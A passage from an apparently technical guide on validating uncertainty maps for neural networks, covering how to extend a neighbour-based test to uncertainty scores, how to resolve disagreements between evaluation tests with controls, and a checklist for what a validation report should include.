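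Rawal and colleagues designed AXE for tabular data and yes-or-no outputs. Extending it to uncertainty scores for tabular data is straightforward. The neighbours would predict a number, such as the variance of an ensemble's predictions, instead of a decision. The wine data would be a good place to try this.

Images are harder because the same pixel position may show a cat's ear in one photo and sky in another. The tester would have to compare regions by their content, perhaps using the network's internal features, and the result would then depend on those features too.

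Missing evidence is the hardest case. The Statue of Liberty photo may have no close neighbours in a dataset without statues, and a lack of similar images is what a vacuity map is supposed to reveal. The absence of neighbours could serve as a prediction of high vacuity, but that would be a new test that needs its own validation. Conflict between two objects is more promising, provided there are enough similar photos. Photos that resemble this one in only the statue or only the parachutist should have low dissonance, and those that resemble it in both should have high dissonance.

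### When tests disagree

The tester should start with the controls. If an edge detector scores as well as the uncertainty map on a test, a good score on that test doesn't support the map. If the test can't distinguish a map known to be correct from a random one, a bad score doesn't count against the uncertainty map.

The next step is to check whether the tests measure the same thing. For example, integrated gradients did well on the blurring test and poorly on the patch-swap test on SVHN, and both results can be right. Together they support a claim about individual pixels but not about regions.

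If the tests do measure the same thing, the tester should match their settings one at a time: the uncertainty score, the images, the replacement for removed pixels and the coarseness of the maps. If the disagreement disappears after one change, the report should state the result for both settings. If it persists, the tester should claim only what holds in every valid test. The tester should not settle the disagreement by a majority vote among the metrics, because several may share the same flaw.

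A failure on a network whose correct map is known, such as one with hand-set weights, should outweigh good results on ordinary photos.

### What a validation report should contain

*Local Additive Feature Attribution* asks authors to state the assumptions behind a map. These are what it means for a feature to be absent, what the method compares the image with, the path between the two, which altered inputs it uses, and how it divides a quantity as it passes back through the network. Not every method involves all five. For an uncertainty map, the report should also include:

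- the claim in one sentence, such as "blurring the marked pixels lowers dissonance more than blurring equally large random patches";
- the formula for the uncertainty score, the training loss and its settings, any artificial images used in training, and the results of the checks on the score;
- the map's full formula, including absolute values, thresholds, rescaling and the colour range;
- how the authors chose the images, how many they excluded, and how much uncertainty the remaining images had;
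- the replacement for removed pixels, the batch size, the treatment of ties, and the raw curves for every score the map claims to explain;
- the results for all four controls in the same tests, with the random map matched for coarseness;
- differences between maps of the same image, with their spread across images and training runs;
- every test the authors ran, including those the map failed, and which settings they chose after seeing results;
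- the code, the trained weights and the maps themselves, so that others can add a control that the authors left out.
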